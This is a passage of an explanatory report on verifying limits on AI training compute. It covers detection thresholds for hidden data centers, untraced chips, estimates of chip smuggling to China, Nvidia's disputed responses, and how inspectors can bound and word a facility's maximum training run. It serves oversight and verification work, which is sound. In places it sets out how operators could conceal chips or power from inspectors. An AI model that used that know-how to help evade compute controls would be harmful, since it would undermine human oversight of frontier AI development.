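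Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. They also note that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. Detection could therefore be better than the table implies.

If the satellite detection threshold stays at 10 MW, the largest training run that could escape notice will grow with each generation of chips. Satellites can detect cooling equipment, so the threshold depends on power, and 10 MW corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only for older chips. A 10 MW supply could run about 2,800 Rubins, or 24,600 H100-equivalents, which could complete 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

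Electricity records offer a separate check with similar limits. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW but can't tell from the load alone whether the customer is training models, mining cryptocurrency or smelting metal. A 100 kW site is one of millions of comparable customers in the United States alone. Utility records also omit power from a site's own generators, such as xAI's turbines in Memphis. Former employees and suppliers may know more than satellite images or meter readings show, although a smaller site has fewer such people.

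All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They describe this range as very uncertain and say they have not investigated concealment enough. The upper end would allow a 90-day run of 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times California's threshold.

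### Chips without a known owner

The number of chips makers have sold also limits how many could be hidden. Researchers trace as many of those chips as they can to their owners, and a hidden site can contain only the rest.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

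Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to calculate how many chips have not been traced to a particular company. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million belonged to others. Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, which is consistent with a total of 20.2 million.

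Most of the 3.36 million chips aren't really hidden. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies as probably the most important group of holders, followed by government-backed projects, firms that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of data-center capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

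A million H100-equivalents could perform about 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any limit in the earlier table. The supply-side bound is therefore far too loose to show that no forbidden run took place. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP with this bound, researchers would have to account for 99.99% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or all but 1,600.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total, though it looked for large sites and didn't attempt a full search. Its newer database of customs records gives locations only by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

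These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the untraced share stays the same, the untraced million will have grown to 2.5 million.

An agreement could stop this growth by tracking new chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be feasible because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, and three companies produce the fast memory. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before tracking began.

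### Estimates of smuggling to China

Some of the chips without a known owner are probably in China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have brought in restricted chips through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

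Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with cases from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the result to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about 25% of all smuggling. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

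The estimated number of smuggled chips depends largely on the assumed detection rate. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The true total is then about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its central value for the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

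Epoch AI also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers and mostly between 204 and 12,000 chips per dealer. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 chips and a much longer upper tail, because both inputs are uncertain.

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are unrelated.

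The export-side list also depends heavily on two companies, which make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The Supermicro-linked case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000.

Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria, at ChinaTalk, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on the CNAS work, so the three estimates corroborate one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk has also approached the problem by working out how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, which doesn't depend on counting smugglers.

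Customs records provide another independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be consistent with smuggling, because an exporter has to hide a shipment that American or Malaysian rules forbid, while the importer has less reason to hide it, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

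At the prices in the Supermicro-linked case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This single route would account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country or officials classifying them differently. The gap shows that a large amount of smuggling is possible, but not what was in the servers.

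The individual cases on record are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, declared as electrical components. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the shipment to a group behind five attempts, including one with 72 servers.

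The news site The Information has alleged that one network moved 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If it is true, the network moved almost as much computing power as all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, some of which probably overlap with it.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia long maintained that there were no diverted chips to count. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025. He argued that the servers were too large and heavy to smuggle, and that a buyer who diverted them would lose access to repairs and spare parts. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports both arguments.

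The weight of the hardware is an obstacle for someone carrying chips in a suitcase, but not for a freight company. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the smuggling of 74 servers with Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million. One defendant had asked in a message for a driver with a forklift. The loss of repairs is a better reason to expect less smuggling, since it makes a smuggled chip less valuable, but dealers in China have still found buyers at well above the original prices.

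Nvidia's strongest evidence concerns Megaspeed, because it sent a team to look. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) covers Huang's sworn testimony to a US Senate committee in December 2026. He said the team had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found nothing to support the allegation. According to Malaysiakini's Malay-language report, he also said that some chips were still in boxes and that Nvidia had the impression Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect some of them. Nvidia put the company on its internal block list as a result. The visit couldn't establish what was in any boxes that stayed closed.

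The available figures don't establish whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia later said that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia claimed to have visited had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted nothing.

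Huang has since changed his position. In his testimony, he accepted that computers with Nvidia chips are smuggled into China, but said this happens further down the supply chain, among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. In written remarks, he said Nvidia "wants to get to the bottom" of the reports about Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to 'get to the bottom'*.

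The remaining dispute is about how much smuggling there is and who is responsible. Nvidia can fairly point out that no court has tested most of the allegations, and that even Epoch AI's median estimate is a small share of the world's chips. But a share that hardly affects Nvidia's accounts can still be a large amount of training compute, which matters to an inspector. In one case on Epoch AI's list, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. If they ended up in one cluster, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

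### When sales records set the expected count

Inspectors may use sales records to decide how many chips they should find. Smuggling makes this number too high for the first buyer and too low for the final owner, because the records still list the chips under the first buyer.

Suppose the maker's records show that two operators in different countries each bought 10,000 H100s, and that 2,000 of the first operator's chips have since gone secretly to the second. Inspectors count 8,000 chips in the first operator's hall and know that 2,000 are missing. The second operator keeps its extra 2,000 in another building, so inspectors count 10,000 chips in its hall, which matches the records, and may conclude that they have seen all its chips. The 2,000 chips they missed could complete 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

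A match with sales records is therefore much weaker evidence than a shortfall. It confirms that the operator still has the chips it bought openly but doesn't rule out others.

According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, Bloomberg found that 22 servers with H800 chips, which the Singapore company Aperia had bought from Dell, had ended up with a company in Shanghai. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a source who knew about the sale. An inspector relying on Dell's records would have expected the servers to be in Singapore, not Shanghai. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

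Missing chips can cause a very large error in a country's total. Chinese customers officially owned about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises that total by 59%, with a range of 26% to 143%. Inspectors can't apply these percentages to a particular operator, because nobody knows how the smuggled chips are distributed, and any one operator may have none or tens of thousands.

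The world total is more reliable, since smuggling moves chips without creating any. Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million should already include the smuggled chips, probably among the 3.36 million that belong to "others". If so, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of that group, based on the median estimate.

Sales records can also be wrong about the first buyer. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, so it may not know how many a given customer has received. When US officials asked about Megaspeed, Nvidia undercounted the chips sold through these companies by 50,000, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc relays. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Those chips are about 44,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the example hall's total.

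Some differences between sales records and chip counts have innocent causes. Epoch AI bases most of its totals on the revenue that chipmakers report when they deliver to their immediate customers. Those customers may still have to build and ship the servers, and installation can take further weeks or months. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest three months make up about a fifth of all those ever sold, so even accurate records could show many more chips than are running. An inspector who finds fewer chips than expected should ask for delivery dates before suspecting diversion.

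According to The Business Times, Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would begin requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that reports where their servers are. These reports could keep sales records up to date for the chips that send them. If a chip stops reporting, it may be broken, switched off or in the wrong country, and someone would still have to check in person.

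## Combining the errors into one range

Suppose inspectors have counted the accelerators in the example hall and must judge whether its operator could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, before their next visit in about 90 days. With 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the plausible maximum is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the threshold, but each input could be wrong, and the combined errors might put the true maximum above it.

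### Low, central and high values

The table gives a range for each input and the evidence behind it.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the inspected floor | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 57 servers opened at random, all matching the declared inventory |
| Chip model | all H100s | all H100s | 500 are B200s | Attestation of the chips in the same 57 servers |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit | Judgement, because inspectors can't see the code |
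| Utilisation (share of that format's peak) | 20% | 40% | 55% | Judgement, from published training runs |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 | Schedule of visits and usual length of a run |
| Uncounted chips (H100-equivalents) | 0 | 0 | 13,400 | 5.5 MW of spare power, if Rubins use all of it |

The low and central values for the chip model are the same because the servers that might be fake already count as empty in the row above.

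The high value for utilisation is based on an estimate from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that language-model training runs at 20% to 60% of peak speed. The estimate's source dates from 2022, before 8-bit training became common, so the 60% needs converting to a share of the 8-bit peak. The same conversion that turned Llama 3.1's 43% into 40% gives 55%. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work, but a low value of 1% would be little help in estimating what a competent operator could do.

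The range for days also follows the Joint Research Centre, which finds that the largest recent runs usually took two to four months.

The European Commission uses the same formula in its guidance to developers and counts every operation equally, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Its worked example assumes that an H100 achieves 50% of its 16-bit peak. That equals 25% of the 8-bit peak, well below the central value of 40% in the table.

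### Which input matters most

Multiplying all the low values gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the uncounted chips to the counted ones and multiplying all the high values gives 2.7 × 10^26, about 28 times as much. This range contains both the European Union's threshold and California's, so it doesn't settle whether the hall could exceed either.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

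| Input changed | Lowest result (FLOP) | Highest result (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the inspected floor | 5.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 |
| Chip model | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.06 |
| Number format | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 3.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 |
| Days | 4.1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 |
| Uncounted chips | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 |

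Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range by the largest factor. But only the uncounted chips can take the result above 10^26 FLOP on their own, so they matter most for this question.

The two inputs that inspectors can measure by opening servers contribute least to the width of the range. Opening 256 servers instead of 57 would take five days instead of one and shrink the full range only from 28-fold to 26-fold. Comparing the main meter with the meters for the counted rooms until the next visit would shrink it to 13-fold, although this comparison could miss about 690 H100-equivalents. Once a modest sample shows no discrepancies, inspectors should spend their remaining time on the power supply.

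### Why the highest figure is improbable

The operator can exceed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP only if at least one input is above its high value, so the figure is an upper bound in that sense. But reaching it would require every input to be at its extreme at the same time, and some of the extremes can't fully coincide. For example, B200s draw more power than H100s, so putting 500 of them in the counted servers would leave less power for hidden Rubins.

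The bound also depends on the high values being real limits. The limit on false servers holds with 95% confidence, and the 55% limit on utilisation is a judgement. Using 100% would raise the bound to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP but would leave no room for dispute about utilisation.

A probability range gives a better idea of what to expect. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of being above its high value and a 5% chance of being below its low one. If the errors are independent, they combine approximately as follows:

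**combined ratio = e^√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …]**

Each r is the ratio of an input's high value to its central value. Leaving uncounted chips aside, the ratios are 1.06 for the chip model, 1.38 for utilisation and 1.33 for days. Their product is 1.95, but the formula gives only 1.54 because the three errors are unlikely to all be large at once. The same method works for the low values, except that each r is the ratio of the central value to the low value.

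| Range without uncounted chips | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All extremes multiplied | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 90% range, independent errors | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, the chance that the counted chips could exceed 10^26 FLOP is about 3%, and the chance that they could exceed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is about 0.6%. These percentages are rough because most of the inputs are judgements, and they are probably too high because 40% utilisation is a generous central value.

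More evidence about the hardware would not make the estimate exact. The Joint Research Centre compared two estimates of training compute for each of 23 models, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's size and training data. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, even though the developers had disclosed the necessary details.

### Errors that aren't independent

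The formula fails when several errors have the same cause, and the most important such cause is deception. An operator that mislabels chips may also hide some. Suppose there is a 5% chance of each of three deceptions: empty servers, faster chips behind old labels, and a hidden room. The chance of all three is one in 8,000 if they are independent, but one in 20 if an operator that cheats always uses all three. Inspectors who find one relabelled server should therefore raise their estimate of uncounted chips as well as relabelled ones.

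The errors are also correlated because some of them depend on the engineers' skill. Engineers who can reach 55% utilisation can probably also train in 8-bit and keep a run going for four months, so the high values are more likely to occur together than the formula implies. Very low utilisation and 16-bit training are less likely to occur together, because the same rate of computation is a larger share of the lower 16-bit peak.

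When an inspector adds up estimates for ten halls, the sampling errors partly cancel because some counts will be too high and others too low. A wrong assumption about utilisation shifts all ten estimates in the same direction, so that error doesn't cancel.

Uncounted chips don't belong in the formula, because their existence depends on a decision by the operator and nobody has a record of how often operators hide chips from inspectors. It is better to give two separate estimates, since an average would describe neither situation. The plausible maximum is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the declaration is complete and the operator adds nothing, and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if Rubins use all the spare power.

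### How many uncounted chips would change the answer

Inspectors can calculate how much deception a training run would require without guessing how likely deception is. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, the operator would need about 16,250 H100s, or 6,250 more than the inspectors counted. The table shows whether the building's 20 MW supply could power the additional chips.

| Additional chips | Number needed | IT power needed | Spare IT power | Enough? |
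|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at the maker's power rating | 6,250 | 9.1 MW | 5.5 MW | no |
| H100, at the power measured in training | 6,250 | 7.1 MW | 8.7 MW | yes |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 2,470 (35 racks) | 4.7 MW | 5.5 MW | yes |
| Rubin | 710 (10 racks) | 2.5 MW | 5.5 MW | yes |

The number of additional H100s the building could power depends on which power figure the inspectors use. At the manufacturer's rating, it could power only 3,800 more, which would bring the hall's training compute to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

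The power supply does not rule out newer chips. Ten Vera Rubin racks would use less than half of the spare power and need only about 64 square metres of floor. To rule them out, inspectors would need to find out how the building distributes its power, check the rooms they haven't entered and prevent deliveries before the next visit.

The number of additional H100s the operator would need also depends on utilisation. It would need 22,500 at 20% utilisation and 1,800 at 55%. At about 65%, the counted chips would be enough.

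The additional chips could also be in another building. A site with 6,250 H100s would draw about 9 MW of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders begin to miss sites below about 10 MW, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about the same size, 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 710 Rubins would need only 2.5 MW, so by either estimate it would be hard to find.

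The operator might not need a new building, because many existing data centers have enough power for the chips. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors track chips instead of buildings. Public databases are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%, and warned that many sites below 100 MW could be missing.

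Uncounted chips hardly affect whether the facility could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The answer would change only if more than 8,300 of the counted chips were missing or unusable, which is practically impossible given that a sample of 57 servers showed no problems.

### Wording the finding

A decision-maker may read only one sentence of the report. Dhami (2018) warns that poorly communicated uncertainty in intelligence reports can lead to bad outcomes even when the analysis is good, and that later reports can compound the error. If inspectors wrote only that the hall "could train up to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP", another agency might mistake this for the expected figure and add its own safety margin.

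American intelligence agencies have rules for this problem. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two fixed sets of terms. This is the first set:

| Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Roughly even chance | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 5–20% | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | 80–95% | 95–99% |

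Likelihood is different from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers had found that combination confusing. For example, "We have high confidence that a violation is unlikely" might sound like strong reassurance even if the chance of a violation were 40%. The university also reports that agencies base confidence mainly on the quality of their sources, and that some also consider the number of assumptions and the potential for deception. Inspectors at a suspected violator's facility may have good evidence about the chips they counted but very little about deception elsewhere.

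Inspectors also need to separate what they saw from what they inferred. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on intelligence writing, uses an airfield to distinguish factual statements from two kinds of estimate. An analyst can estimate with some assurance what kind of airfield it is, but whether its owners will extend the runway is "literally unknowable". In the example hall, the number of servers is a fact, the utilisation the operator could reach is a judgement, and whether the operator will install more chips next month is unknowable.

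The finding for the example hall is firm or doubtful depending on the limit. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, the finding is firm. The highest values in the first table give only 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and even if the operator replaced every chip with a Rubin and reached 55% utilisation for 120 days, it would complete only about 5.5 × 10^26. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the finding is doubtful, because the operator could reach it only with chips that nobody saw, or by running the counted ones far more efficiently than published runs suggest. The table shows how inspectors might word the two findings.

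| | Limit of 10^27 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The operator almost certainly cannot complete a run of this size in the building within 120 days. | The operator is very unlikely to be able to complete a run of this size within 90 days using only the chips we counted. |
| What we counted | We counted 1,250 servers and opened 57 at random. Each held eight H100s. The building has 20 MW of IT power. | The same. |
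| What we assumed | The building has no other power supply, and utilisation will not exceed 55%. | The operator has no other chips for the run, will add none before the next visit, and cannot exceed 65% utilisation. |
| What would overturn it | About 36 MW of IT power, all used for Rubins, or a much longer run. | Ten Vera Rubin racks, 35 GB200 racks or 6,250 H100s, here or at another site linked to this one. |
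| Confidence | High. The conclusion would hold even if the operator replaced every chip. | High for the count, moderate for utilisation, low for the absence of other chips. |

The second judgement uses "very unlikely", although the calculated chance of 3% falls under "almost no chance". The calculation depends on judged ranges and assumes independent errors, so the more cautious term is easier to defend. Without the words "using only the chips we counted", the judgement would be a claim about the operator, which the inspection can't support.

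ODNI also requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and consider other explanations. Construction plans and orders for new chips would favour an innocent explanation for the 5.5 MW of spare power, but those chips might still arrive before the next visit.

If the host refuses to let inspectors read the meter, the inspectors should report the refusal and give the higher estimate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach in itself. The inspectors could then report a breach without claiming that hidden racks exist.
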